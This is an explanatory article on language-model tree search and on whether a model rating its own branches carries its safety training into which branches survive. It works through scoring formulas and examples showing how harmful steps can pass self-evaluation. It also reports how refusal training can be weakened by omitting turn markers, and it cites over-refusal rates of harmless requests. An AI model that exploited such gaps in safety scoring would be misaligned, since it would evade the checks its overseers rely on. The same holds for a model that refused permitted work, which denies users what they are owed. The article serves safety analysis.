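# Same-model self-evaluation in tree search, and whether it carries safety training into the choice of branches

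## Tree search with a language model, and the question about safety

Tree search with a language model solves a problem in steps. A program asks the model for several possible next steps, gets a rating for each, keeps the highest-rated ones and repeats until it has an answer. The best-known version, *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), uses one model both to write the steps and to rate them. Developers usually give such a model safety training so that it refuses or avoids harmful requests. It is an open question whether that training still affects how the model rates its own steps, and so whether it steers the search away from harmful ones.

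### One model in several roles

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a text, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training.

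A prompt is the text that the user or the program gives the model. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) treats prompting as a way to shape the probabilities of what follows. With a half-finished puzzle, the likely continuations are moves if the prompt says "list some possible next moves" and verdicts if it asks "can this still be solved?" One model can therefore use the same weights to act as both the proposer, which writes candidate steps, and the evaluator, which rates them. This arrangement is same-model self-evaluation.

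The model also keeps nothing between calls except what the program puts back into the next prompt. In Sharon's account, the search program stores the tree, decides where to go next, and calls the model at fixed points. Saying that the model chooses a branch is therefore a little imprecise, because the model supplies ratings and a few lines of ordinary code choose the branch.

A thought is a unit of text that forms one step. Yao and colleagues used a word or two for crosswords, one equation for an arithmetic puzzle and a short plan for a piece of writing. Their rule of thumb was that a thought should be small enough for the model to produce varied candidates and big enough for it to judge whether each one helps. A branch is a sequence of thoughts that starts from the problem, at the root of the tree, and may or may not reach a finished answer.

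In the arithmetic puzzle, the player must make 24 from four numbers, such as 4, 9, 10 and 13. One possible first thought is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. The player can then reach 24 with 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24. Another first thought is 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13, and no combination of those makes 24. A good evaluator rates the first branch high and the second low. The program then prunes the second, meaning it drops that branch and everything that could have grown from it. Backtracking means leaving a branch that turns out to be unpromising and returning to an earlier point to try something else.

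### Three ways to move through the tree

Breadth-first search advances all the surviving branches one level at a time. At each level, the proposer extends every branch, the evaluator rates the results, and the program keeps a fixed number of the best. (Textbook breadth-first search keeps every branch. The version that cuts some at each level is also called beam search.) Yao and colleagues used it for the arithmetic puzzle, where it raised GPT-4's share of games solved from 4% to 74%. Sharon points out that the search never returns to a branch it has cut, so a single bad rating early on can't be corrected later.

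Depth-first search follows one branch at a time. The program picks the most promising thought at each step until it reaches an answer or the evaluator rates the branch as hopeless. Then it backtracks and tries the next candidate. A branch only has to score above a threshold to be kept, whereas it has to rank among the best when the program keeps a fixed number of branches.

Monte Carlo tree search comes from computer Go. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes four phases. The program moves down the tree, favoring branches that have done well but giving some weight to those it has seldom tried. It adds new thoughts where it stops. It then simulates the rest of the branch to estimate the outcome, and uses the result to update the record of every point on the path. After many rounds, each branch has a running record rather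 than a single evaluation. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Reasoning via Planning works like this, with the language model predicting both the state that each step leads to and the reward for it.

### Where explicit search is in use now

*Chain-in-Tree* (2025) reports that this kind of search is often 10 to 20 times slower than simpler prompting methods. The 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues finds that the extra time is worthwhile mostly where something reliable can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. In those fields, researchers routinely report gains of 10 to 40% from Monte Carlo methods over always taking the most probable token. For open-ended writing, which has no such check, the gains are usually marginal. If the evaluator's ratings have little to do with correctness, more search can make the results worse.

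Some prominent recent systems take their scores from outside the model. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which a language model rewrites scientific code and the system runs each version to measure how well it performs. The search found 40 new methods for analysing single-cell data that beat the top human-made ones on a public leaderboard. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) take the reward for their search from the compiler of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, although they keep a critic to judge the quality of subgoals. Their audit showed that the compiler is not a perfect evaluator, because some proofs compiled and passed the standard scan while relying on the axiom that Lean uses as a stand-in for a missing proof.

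*Idea Search* (2026) describes tree search as increasingly popular for hard coding and engineering problems, and notes that it can stall or go round in circles. These tasks have a numerical score to improve. No comparable check exists for harm, since a test suite can show that a program runs but not whether anyone should run it. Without an outside check, the search relies on a model's opinion. Sharon observes that in the creative writing task of Yao and colleagues, the language model supplies both the ratings along the way and the final test, because no program could supply either. Same-model self-evaluation therefore matters most in the kind of task where search has so far helped least, which somewhat narrows the practical reach of the question.

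Reasoning models offer another way to try alternatives. Besta, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Language Models*, separate explicit systems, which run a search outside the weights, from implicit ones, whose training has built the whole reasoning process into the weights. DeepSeek's R1, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), is implicit and writes one long response in which it checks a step, gives it up and tries another. Its developers also tried Monte Carlo tree search as a training method, but abandoned it because text allows vastly more continuations than chess does and because it is hard to train a model to rate each step well. They still list tree search as a possible complement to R1 at answer time, alongside sampling many responses and taking the most common answer, which raised its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from 79.8% to 86.7%.

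Explicit tree search and reasoning inside the model are no longer clearly separate. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes a line of work that trains models on written-out searches, including the failures, so that they learn to backtrack without an external program. In theorem proving, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that some newer systems have replaced explicit search with reasoning inside the model. An engineer can also combine the two by using a reasoning model in a tree search, where it thinks at length before it proposes or rates a branch.

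The difference still matters for safety. In a single chain of thought, the model proposes a step and questions it in the same text, and no separate score determines whether the step is kept. In an explicit tree, a separate call with its own prompt produces the rating, so an engineer can reword that prompt, log the answers, or use another model for the rating. Evidence about how a reasoning model corrects itself mid-thought is suggestive for tree search, but it comes from a different set-up.

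### What safety training changes

Safety training comes after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It makes the model refuse, avoid or warn against harmful actions. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) lists some of the main methods: training a model to criticise and revise its own answers against a written constitution, rewarding it according to explicit rules, and deliberative alignment. According to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), deliberative alignment aims to give the model the ability to identify the relevant safety policies and reason over them before it responds.

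DeepSeek, for example, collected 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and used them to train a separate reward model. In the last part of R1's training, that model scored R1's responses to such prompts, and R1 learned to write responses that scored well. The safety score covered the whole response, including the reasoning, while the helpfulness score covered only the final summary. So the safety training put some pressure on R1's intermediate steps, which are its closest equivalent to thoughts in a tree.

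Safety training can affect both what a model will write and how it judges when prompted to, and both matter in a tree search. It does not necessarily affect them equally. A model trained by self-criticism practises judging, whereas in DeepSeek's recipe the reward model judged R1's outputs. R1 may well have learned some judgement from this, but it did not practise judging in this part of its training.

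There is some evidence that recognizing harm and refusing can be separate processes inside a model. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) examined the internal states of small chat models as they read harmful and harmless instructions. At the end of the instruction, the states grouped by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, after the fixed markers that close the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. The two groupings did not always correlate strongly. Leaving out the closing markers cut one Llama 3 model's refusals of harmful requests from 96% to 58.9%. These experiments used single requests without search, so it is only a guess that in tree search a model might write a harmful thought as proposer and still give it a low score as evaluator.

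How much protection safety training provides in the first place is a separate question. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training refusal on three models. No method met all three of the study's goals, which were to avoid relying on a few fragile components, preserve general ability and allow correction by small edits. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Both had a perfect safety score when the text stated the harmful aim outright, but scored lower when they had to infer it from fragments. They also refused 41.2% and 36.4% of harmless requests, compared with 1.6% before the extra training.

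That result about fragments should concern anyone who builds a tree search, because the method splits a plan into small pieces by design. Each thought may look harmless even when the branch as a whole does not. The evaluator can usually read the entire branch so far, which helps, but it still has to work out what the thoughts add up to.

### The same weights, two conclusions

The hopeful argument is that safety training changed the same weights that produce the ratings, and the ratings decide which branches survive. On this argument, whatever the model learned about avoiding harm has another chance to act at every step, including on thoughts the model proposed despite that training. Neither a compiler nor a scorer trained only to spot correct answers provides this second check.

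Yao and colleagues discuss a related question in a closing note to *Tree of Thoughts*. They warn that search could facilitate harmful uses once models act on the outside world, and add that readable thoughts improve "the opportunity for human alignment". This second point is about people reading the tree rather than the model scoring it, and the paper doesn't test whether either makes search safer.

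The rating prompt is a weak point in the argument. Sharon notes that common implementations prompt the model to rate how likely a branch is to succeed. A model can answer that question without using what it learned in safety training.

The sceptical argument also starts from the shared weights: if the proposer and the evaluator have the same weights, they share their mistakes. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, distinguish random error, which more samples can average away, from systematic error, which they cannot. When a model's critique comes from the same misconception as its draft, revision may simply rephrase the mistake. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that reasoning paths sampled from one model are not necessarily independent or free of shared biases. *Interaction Scaling*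 (2026) makes the stronger claim that longer reasoning and repeated sampling both draw on the same frozen weights and the same prompt, and that new information comes only from an outside instrument, such as a test runner. The sceptic also points to self-preference, the tendency of an evaluator to rate its own text above equally good text from elsewhere.

All three works study whether answers are correct, and none measures harm. A model could carry both its arithmetic mistakes and its aversion to harm from one role to another. The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they are often about different errors.

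Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a server, and the proposer suggests deleting a folder that holds the only backup. The evaluator may rate this step highly because it fails to recognize that the folder is the only backup, which is an error of ability. Or it may recognize this and still rate the step highly because it frees up space. That is an error of value, although one could fairly blame the prompt if its only criterion was space. Either way, the search gets a false pass, a bad branch that the evaluator rates as acceptable.

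Safety training mainly affects errors of value. It can make a model weigh a harm that it recognises, but it helps much less when the model fails to recognise the harm. Errors of ability are easy to find in the original experiments. In the crossword experiments of Yao and colleagues, GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct boards, apparently because it did not recognise rare words. For example, it took "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a typing mistake. Training in harmlessness would not have saved those branches. A count of the harmful branches that survive a search therefore mixes the two kinds of error, unless the experimenter also checks whether the model recognises the harm when asked about it directly.

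## How a model scores its own branches

Safety training can affect which branch a tree search chooses only through the scores used to compare branches. Some scores reuse the model's probabilities from generating a step, so steps the model was more likely to write score higher. For others, the program shows the model the step in a new prompt and asks it to evaluate the step.

Suppose safety training has made a model unlikely to write a step that wipes a customer's disk. A scoring term that reuses the model's probabilities will give that step a low score, even though no prompt mentions harm. But this term is not an independent check, because a harmful step that the model is likely to write will score well. A separate judgment by the model can contradict its proposal, but the result depends on the criteria in the prompt. The main schemes combine these two kinds of score in different proportions.

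### Verdicts and votes in Tree of Thoughts

Yao and colleagues treat each node of the tree as a state, s, which consists of the problem and the thoughts so far. A generator, G(p, s, k), uses the model p to produce k candidates for the next thought. For a writing task, the program runs the same prompt k times, because there are so many possible paragraphs that independent samples differ. In a puzzle with few possible moves, independent samples would often repeat each other, so the program prompts the model once for a list of different moves.

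The evaluator, V(p, S), then scores every state in a set S. Under a "value" prompt, the model reasons briefly about one state at a time and gives it a score from 1 to 10 or a label such as "sure" or "impossible", which the program turns into a number. The reasoning can include trying a few moves ahead or ruling a state out by common sense (1, 2 and 3 are too small to make 24). Under a "vote" prompt, the model compares all the states at once and picks the most promising, which scores 1 while the rest score 0. Voting suits qualities that are hard to score in isolation, such as whether a passage is coherent. The program can repeat either prompt and combine the answers.

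With both prompts, the model makes a separate judgment. The evaluator receives the state but not the probability the proposer assigned to the thought.

Here, breadth-first search keeps the b states with the highest values at each level, and depth-first search abandons a state s if its value V(s) is at or below a set threshold.

In the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle in which four numbers must make 24, GPT-4 labelled each candidate "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program sampled three labels per candidate and kept five candidates (b = 5). It did not fix k, the number of moves listed, in advance. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026), which follows the same protocol, explains that the language model determines this number.

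In a hypothetical run on the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, the proposer lists eight thoughts, and the program counts "sure" as 20 points, "maybe" as 1 and "impossible" as 0.

| Thought | Numbers left | Three labels | Points | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | sure, sure, sure | 60 | yes |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | sure, sure, maybe | 41 | yes |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | sure, maybe, maybe | 22 | yes |
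| 9 − 4 = 5 | 5, 10, 13 | maybe, maybe, maybe | 3 | yes |
| 13 − 4 = 9 | 9, 9, 10 | maybe, maybe, impossible | 2 | yes |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | maybe, impossible, impossible | 1 | no |
| 10 + 13 = 23 | 4, 9, 23 | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0 | no |
| 4 × 9 = 36 | 10, 13, 36 | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0 | no |

The top three thoughts can all lead to 24. The next two can't, but the search keeps them because it has five places to fill. The proposer then extends all five branches, and if each yields eight candidates, the evaluator must produce 120 labels, three for each candidate. The solution continues from the top row with 10 − 4 = 6, which should receive three "sure" labels.

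The two useless branches survived because breadth-first search ranks candidates against each other and sets no minimum score. It would keep five branches even if the evaluator labelled every one of them "impossible". Yao and colleagues mention keeping fewer branches in such cases, but only to save money. If the labels measured harm instead, the program would need some minimum score before a bad label could block a branch.

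The rise from 4% to 74% was measured on 100 fairly hard games. The 4% was for chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes its three equations in one pass. Around 60% of those attempts had already failed after the first equation, so being able to drop a bad start helped a lot. Sampling alone explains only part of the gain, because chain-of-thought prompting solved just 49% of the games even when any success in 100 attempts counted, and it generated slightly more text than the tree search did.

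When the tree search kept only one branch at each level (b = 1), it solved 45% of games. The evaluator then has to be right at every level, while keeping five branches leaves room for error. Rating quality was also not the main constraint in this game, since the search still solved 64% when the weaker GPT-3.5 rated the branches.

In the creative writing task, the model had to write four paragraphs, each ending with one of four given sentences. It wrote five plans and voted five times on which was "most promising for the instruction", then wrote five full passages from the winning plan and voted five times on those. In blind comparisons of 100 pairs, some of the paper's authors preferred the resulting passage to a chain-of-thought passage in 41, preferred the chain-of-thought passage in 21, and found the two about equally coherent in the other 38.

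For crosswords, the program used depth-first search with a stricter rule, pruning a branch if the evaluator judged any remaining clue impossible to fill. This method got 60% of words right and solved 4 of 20 puzzles. Without pruning, it got 41.5% of words right and solved 1 puzzle, so pruning helped overall even though it also cut off some correct boards. A harm check could work the same way, with one serious objection outweighing any number of good points. To decide which branches to explore first, the program used the confidence levels that the proposer gave with its suggested words, combined over five rounds of proposals, rather than the evaluator's judgments.

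### Rewards in Reasoning via Planning

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu et al., 2023) uses one model to propose actions, predict the state each action leads to, and supply most of the rewards that guide a Monte Carlo tree search. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks, an action is a move such as picking up the orange block, and a state is a description of where the blocks are. In GSM8K, a set of school math problems, an action is a smaller question, and a state contains the answers so far.

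The paper describes four rewards, which a designer can mix to suit the task:

- **Likelihood of the action.** This is the log probability that the model assigns to the text of the action, given the state and some worked examples. The paper likens it to the model's instinct.
- **Confidence of the state.** The model answers the smaller question several times, and the reward is the share of samples that give the most common answer.
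- **Self-evaluation.** The prompt asks "Is this reasoning step correct?" and the reward is the probability that the next word is "Yes". The wording varies with the task.
- **Task heuristic.** Ordinary code computes this one. In Blocksworld it counts how many of the goal's conditions the predicted state meets.

The first two rewards reuse the model's own probabilities, since counting repeated answers is a way of estimating them. Only self-evaluation requires a separate judgment. It uses the probability of "Yes", which is a finer measure than Tree of Thoughts' three-way label, but the model has to answer without writing out any reasoning first. That could matter for a model whose safety training taught it to reason over a policy before responding.

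As it moves down the tree, the program picks at each state s the action a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + w × √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

This rule is called UCT, or "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". Q(s, a) estimates the future reward of taking action a in state s. N(s) counts the visits to the state so far, N(s, a) counts the visits to the state that the action leads to, and w sets the weight given to exploration. Suppose a program has visited a state ten times with w = 1. It took action A eight times, with an estimated reward of 0.7, and action B twice, with an estimated reward of 0.5. The rule gives A a total of about 1.24 and B about 1.57, so the program tries B next, despite its lower estimate.

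A low rating therefore makes the program visit a branch less often. Unlike in a search that prunes, the branch stays in the tree, and the program can visit it more often again later.

The program simulates a new branch to its end by repeatedly taking the action with the best immediate reward, leaving out rewards that take a lot of compute. For an action it has never tried, it uses a reward that takes little compute, such as self-evaluation, as a first estimate of Q. The model's score for its own step can therefore determine which branches the program explores early.

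At the end of a simulated branch, the program passes the rewards back up the path and updates Q for each action on it. For the mathematics problems, Q(s, a) is the highest average reward from that action to the end of any path found so far. After a fixed number of rounds, the program has to pick a complete path, and Hao and colleagues found that picking the one with the highest reward often worked best.

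Averaging step scores can favor a path with a harmful step, even when the evaluator recognizes the harm and scores that step very low. For example, a path whose harmful step scores 0.1 and whose other three steps score 0.9 averages 0.7, so it beats a path whose four steps all score 0.6.

### Which rewards did the work

The main Blocksworld experiments used LLaMA-33B, an early open model from Meta. With chain-of-thought prompting it solved 17% of puzzles that needed two moves and 2% of those that needed four. With 20 rounds of search it solved 100% and 88%, and also 42% of the six-move puzzles. Hao and colleagues then varied the rewards:

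| Rewards used in Blocksworld | Share solved |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.02 |
| Self-evaluation alone | 0.14 |
| Task heuristic alone | 0.21 |
| Action likelihood alone | 0.46 |
| Action likelihood and task heuristic | 0.88 |
| All three | 0.91 |

Self-evaluation was the weakest reward on its own, and adding it to the other two raised the score only from 0.88 to 0.91. The scores are all consistent with fractions of the 57 four-move puzzles, and if they come from that set, the increase is two more puzzles solved. The big gain came from combining the probability the model gave the next move with code that measured progress towards the goal.

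The mathematics results look different. On the first 300 GSM8K problems, the confidence reward alone gave 35.0% accuracy after one round of search. Adding action likelihood raised this to 37.3%, and adding self-evaluation instead raised it to 41.0%. After ten rounds, confidence with self-evaluation still scored highest at 45.0%, but confidence alone was close behind at 44.7%, and confidence with likelihood scored 42.3%. Pooling the answers from all ten rounds raised these scores to 50.3%, 49.0% and 44.3% respectively.

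Self-evaluation helped most in mathematics, though mainly when the search was short. After ten rounds without pooling, its advantage over confidence alone was one problem out of 300. The experiment didn't test how well self-evaluation guides a search when it is the only reward.

The paper's explanation has two parts. First, a Blocksworld move is short and follows a fixed pattern, so its probability mostly reflects whether the move is sensible. A step in a mathematics problem is a free-form sentence, so its probability also depends on incidental choices of wording. Second, self-evaluation helps where a mistake is easier to recognise afterwards than to avoid. This is often true of arithmetic slips but less true of block moves, because judging a move takes several more steps of planning.

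If this explanation is right, a separate judgment might catch a step that is visibly harmful, such as an instruction to send a customer's password to a stranger. It might be less likely to catch a step that is harmful only because of what happens later, since judging that is more like judging a block move. This is an extrapolation, because neither task involved harm. LLaMA-33B also had no safety training. The GPT-4 used in the Tree of Thoughts experiments did, but that training had no bearing on a puzzle about the number 24.

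### Multiplying, adding and steering

Other schemes use much the same ingredients and differ mostly in how they combine them. Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, multiply the terms. A chain of steps gets the score

E = product over all steps of P^λ × C^(1−λ)

Here P is the probability with which the model wrote the step. C is the probability that the same model picks the option for "correct" when given a multiple-choice question about whether the step is correct. The weight λ, normally 0.5, sets the balance between the two. The program draws the surviving chains at random, with better odds for higher scores, to keep some variety.

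A product penalizes a bad step more than an average does. The path that scored 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 has a product of about 0.07, while four steps of 0.6 give about 0.13, so the steadier path now ranks higher. One very low judgment can give a chain a low rank if λ gives the judgment enough weight.

Xie and colleagues tested the scheme on GSM8K with Codex, an OpenAI model for code, which wrote each step as a line of Python. Codex solved 72.0% of problems without the search and 80.2% when the combined score guided the search. Either term alone did worse than the combination, with self-evaluation at 74.5% and generation probability at 77.1%. The paper's text and formula disagree about which end of λ corresponds to which term, so those two figures may be swapped.

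In the same paper, generation probability tracked how natural the text was, while self-evaluation was better at finding logical errors. The scores for right and wrong answers were clearly different in arithmetic, but the difference was negligible in common-sense questions. Self-evaluation sometimes marked down correct code because of a badly named variable, and it tended to give lower scores to steps that contained a hedge such as "it seems". Safety-trained models often hedge and warn, so an evaluator that treats such language as a sign of error could mark down the more careful branch, although the paper doesn't test this.

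Language Agent Tree Search applies the idea to agents that act through tools. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, add two terms together:

V(s) = λ × LM(s) + (1 − λ) × SC(s)

LM(s) is a separate judgment in which the model reasons about the branch and then scores its correctness. SC(s) is higher for actions that the model proposes repeatedly from the same state, so it reuses the proposer's own preferences. If a branch fails, the model also writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The program adds this reflection to the prompts for later proposals and ratings, so the proposer and evaluator share it as well as their weights.

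In this scheme, GPT-3.5 correctly answered 63% of a set of questions that required looking things up in Wikipedia, but only 37% without the model's separate score. Removing only the reflections lowered accuracy by five points. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the score's quality to the evaluator seeing the result of an action before rating it. The agent also received feedback from the test environment on whether each final answer was right, which is an unusual advantage.

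The environment carries out every candidate action before the evaluator scores it. This is harmless for a Wikipedia search, where the program can return to an earlier state by restoring the earlier text. But dropping a branch doesn't restore a deleted file or unsend an email. The paper lists the need to return to earlier states as a limitation, and warns that more capable agents may bring risks such as running malware. For actions that can't be undone, even a perfect harm score would come too late unless the program obtained it before acting.

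The proposer's probabilities can also influence a search without being part of any reward. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Exploration with Adaptive Gating for Efficient Problem Solving with Language Models*, replace UCT with a rule known as PUCT, which picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + w × π(a | s) × √N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1)

The new factor, π(a | s), is the probability that the model proposes the action. It shrinks the exploration bonus for unlikely actions, so the program seldom explores them. If safety training has made a harmful step improbable, this rule would steer the search away from it. The rule would equally discourage a cautious alternative that the model rarely proposes. Switching from UCT to PUCT had little effect on accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model solved about five more GSM8K problems out of 400 with PUCT, and one more science question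 out of 400.

Lee and colleagues grouped proposals that meant the same thing and added up their probabilities. Four proposals for a GSM8K problem contained on average only 2.3 different ideas at the first level of the tree and 1.8 at the fourth. A search that keeps the best of four steps may therefore be choosing between only two ideas, and if both are harmful, no scoring rule can pick a harmless one.

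Many commercial models don't reveal the probabilities that these formulas need. *Cost-Augmented Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Planning* (Zhang and Liu, 2025) adapts the likelihood reward from Reasoning via Planning for use with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It asks the model to describe in words how likely each action is, then converts the words to numbers, from 0.01 for "Impossible" to 1.00 for "Almost Certain". The reward still represents likelihood, but what a model says it would probably do may not match what it does, so the scores no longer automatically reflect how likely the model is to propose each action.

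Other recent methods differ in smaller ways. *SELT* (2025) uses self-evaluation instead of training a separate reward model, and at many points in the tree it randomly chooses whether to follow the best existing branch or add a new one. In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues describe RethinkMCTS, which combines the model's assessment of its code with the result of running it. They also list search methods for knowledge-heavy tasks that score a path by its weakest step. That rule would suit a harm score well, because good steps could never make up for a bad one.

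Work on agents has raised a more general doubt about terms that reuse the model's probabilities. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) examines Self-Certainty and DeepConf, which score an action by the model's confidence in its own words. It points out that high confidence may reflect common phrasing as well as progress towards the goal. The same would apply to safety, since a harmful command in a very common format could be more probable per word than a harmless one in an unusual format.

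### What has replaced the 2023 results

The scores from 2023 are now mainly of historical interest. They also depended heavily on the model, and Tree of Thoughts solved only 19% of the Game of 24 puzzles with GPT-3.5. *Adaptive Graph of Thoughts* (2025) cites a later run in which Tree of Thoughts with GPT-4 solved 41% of 100 randomly chosen games, compared with the original 74%. The paper's own method, which builds a graph of sub-problems as it goes, solved half of the 20 hardest games with the much smaller GPT-4o mini. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* reports 81% on the game with fewer tokens than Tree of Thoughts.

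Simpler methods can also do about as well as tree search. In tests by Lee and colleagues, the Llama 3 model solved 84.5% of GSM8K problems when it answered each one ten times and the program took the most common answer. Tree of Thoughts solved 78.5% and Reasoning via Planning 82.5%, and each needed more than 100 model calls per problem. Lee and colleagues' improved search did slightly better than voting, at 86.0%, partly because it skips the tree whenever the ten answers mostly agree.

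Reasoning models have made a bigger difference. Zhang and Liu gave DeepSeek-R1 Blocksworld puzzles of two to twelve moves with no limit on cost, and it solved between 84% and 100% at every length without any external search. Their own tree search with GPT-4.1 solved 76% at six moves and 4% at twelve. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper reports that voting over many answers from an older type of model still performs worse than R1, even when both generate the same amount of text.

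Tree search kept an advantage when plans also had to stay within a budget. Zhang and Liu gave each move a cost and set the budget at the lowest possible total. R1 alone solved 2% of six-move puzzles, while tree search solved 71% with GPT-4.1 and 73% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A budget resembles a safety rule in that a plan can reach its goal and still be unacceptable. But the program added up the costs itself and stopped any branch that went over budget, whereas checking for harmful steps would usually require a model's judgment.

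### The scoring terms side by side

The table sorts the terms by source. Counts of repeated samples appear with the probabilities because both estimate the same thing. The last column lists signals that don't depend on the model's evaluation of its own work.

| Scheme | Reuses the model's own probabilities | Asks for a separate judgment | Comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts, Game of 24 (Yao and colleagues) | Nothing | "Sure", "maybe" or "impossible", sampled three times | Nothing |
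| Tree of Thoughts, creative writing | Nothing | Five votes for the most promising candidate | Nothing |
| Tree of Thoughts, crosswords | Nothing directly, though the proposer states its confidence in each word | Whether each remaining clue is still possible | Nothing |
| Reasoning via Planning, Blocksworld (Hao and colleagues) | Log probability of the action | Probability of "Yes", in the ablation only | Number of goal conditions met |
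| Reasoning via Planning, GSM8K | Agreement among sampled answers | Probability of "Yes" when asked if the step is useful | Nothing |
| Self-evaluation guided beam search (Xie and colleagues) | Probability of the step | Probability of choosing "correct" | Nothing |
| Language Agent Tree Search (Zhou and colleagues) | How often the model repeats an action | Score for the branch, given after feedback | Result from the environment |
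| Semantic exploration (Lee and colleagues) | Probability of the step, used to steer the search, and agreement among answers | Probability of "Yes" when asked if the step is useful | Nothing |
| Cost-augmented search (Zhang and Liu) | Nothing | Likelihood of the action, stated in words | Progress towards the goal, minus cost |

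## Whether safety training affects a score that asks only about success

The evaluators described so far answer questions about success, so their scores don't measure harm. This kind of question is also easy to reuse. Yao and colleagues applied a general voting prompt to school mathematics and yes-or-no questions with only a few extra lines of code.

Safety training could still influence which branch the search chooses. If it keeps the proposer from writing a harmful step, that step can't be chosen. If the proposer does write one, a scheme that scores steps partly by their probability may penalize it for being unlikely. The evaluator may also mark the step down because it is harmful, even though it was prompted to judge only success. Or the evaluator may refuse to rate the step, and the program then has to use some default.

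### Where each route exists

| Scheme | Proposer can leave the step out | Likelihood term penalizes it | Evaluator can mark it down unasked | Evaluator can refuse to rate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning via Planning, Blocksworld | No, code lists the legal moves | Yes | No, the main version has no self-evaluation | No, for the same reason |
| Reasoning via Planning, GSM8K | Yes | No | Yes | Only as a lower probability of "Yes" |
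| Self-evaluation guided beam search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only as a lower probability of "correct" |

Tree of Thoughts has no likelihood term, so any protection has to come from what the proposer leaves out or from how the evaluator behaves. The proposer may offer less protection than it seems to when the prompt asks for a list of different moves. After writing the obvious ones, the model has to write something else, and a step it would rarely choose first could appear at the end of the list.

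The setup of Reasoning via Planning varies by task. For Blocksworld, Hao and colleagues had the program generate every legal move from the rules of the puzzle. A harmful move would therefore enter the tree regardless of how the model had been trained, and safety training could affect the score only through the likelihood term.

Two details of the Blocksworld set-up would weaken that term. First, when the program uses the model to score how likely a move is, it can present the current state as the start of a new puzzle, without the earlier moves. This makes the last few moves easier to score, but a step that is harmful only because of an earlier one would seem harmless unless the description of the state happened to record the earlier step. Second, the program gives a very large reward to any plan that meets all the goal's conditions, to make sure that it selects that plan. A harmful shortcut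 to the goal would get the same reward, which would probably outweigh any penalty for unlikely steps.

For GSM8K the reverse is true. The model writes the smaller questions itself, so it can leave out a harmful one, but the reward has no likelihood term. Hao and colleagues also tried logic problems, with a reward that came from self-evaluation. The search produced a fully correct proof for 78.8% of them, compared with 64.8% for chain-of-thought prompting. That version is the closest to Tree of Thoughts and has the same gap.

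### How much weight the likelihood needs

Suppose the proposer gives a harmful step a probability of 0.02 and a harmless one a probability of 0.5. The evaluator, asked only about success, gives the harmful step a 0.9 chance of reaching the goal and the harmless one a 0.6 chance. The harmful step might be a shortcut, such as deleting a folder to free up space. A program could combine the two numbers as

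score = α × log(proposal probability) + (1 − α) × log(success chance)

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the proposer's own preference. The harmless step leads on proposal probability by log(0.5 / 0.02), which is about 3.22 in natural logarithms. The harmful step leads on success by log(0.9 / 0.6), or about 0.41. The harmless step therefore wins only if

α × 3.22 > (1 − α) × 0.41

which means that α must exceed about 0.11. With α = 0, as in Tree of Thoughts, the harmful step wins whenever the proposer writes it. In a single sample that happens one time in fifty, and more often as the number of candidates grows.

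The threshold of 0.11 depends heavily on the numbers chosen, so the likelihood term may not protect against harmful steps as easily as that figure suggests. The table keeps the harmless step's proposal probability at 0.5 and the harmful step's success chance at 0.9, and varies the harmful step's proposal probability and the harmless step's success chance.

| Probability of proposing the harmful step | Success chance of the harmless step | α must exceed |
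|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | no value is enough |

In the third row, the harmful route is much easier than the harmless one, so the likelihood term needs a large weight to prevent the harmful choice, even when the proposer is much less likely to write the harmful step. In the last row, the proposer is equally likely to write either step, so the likelihood term is useless.

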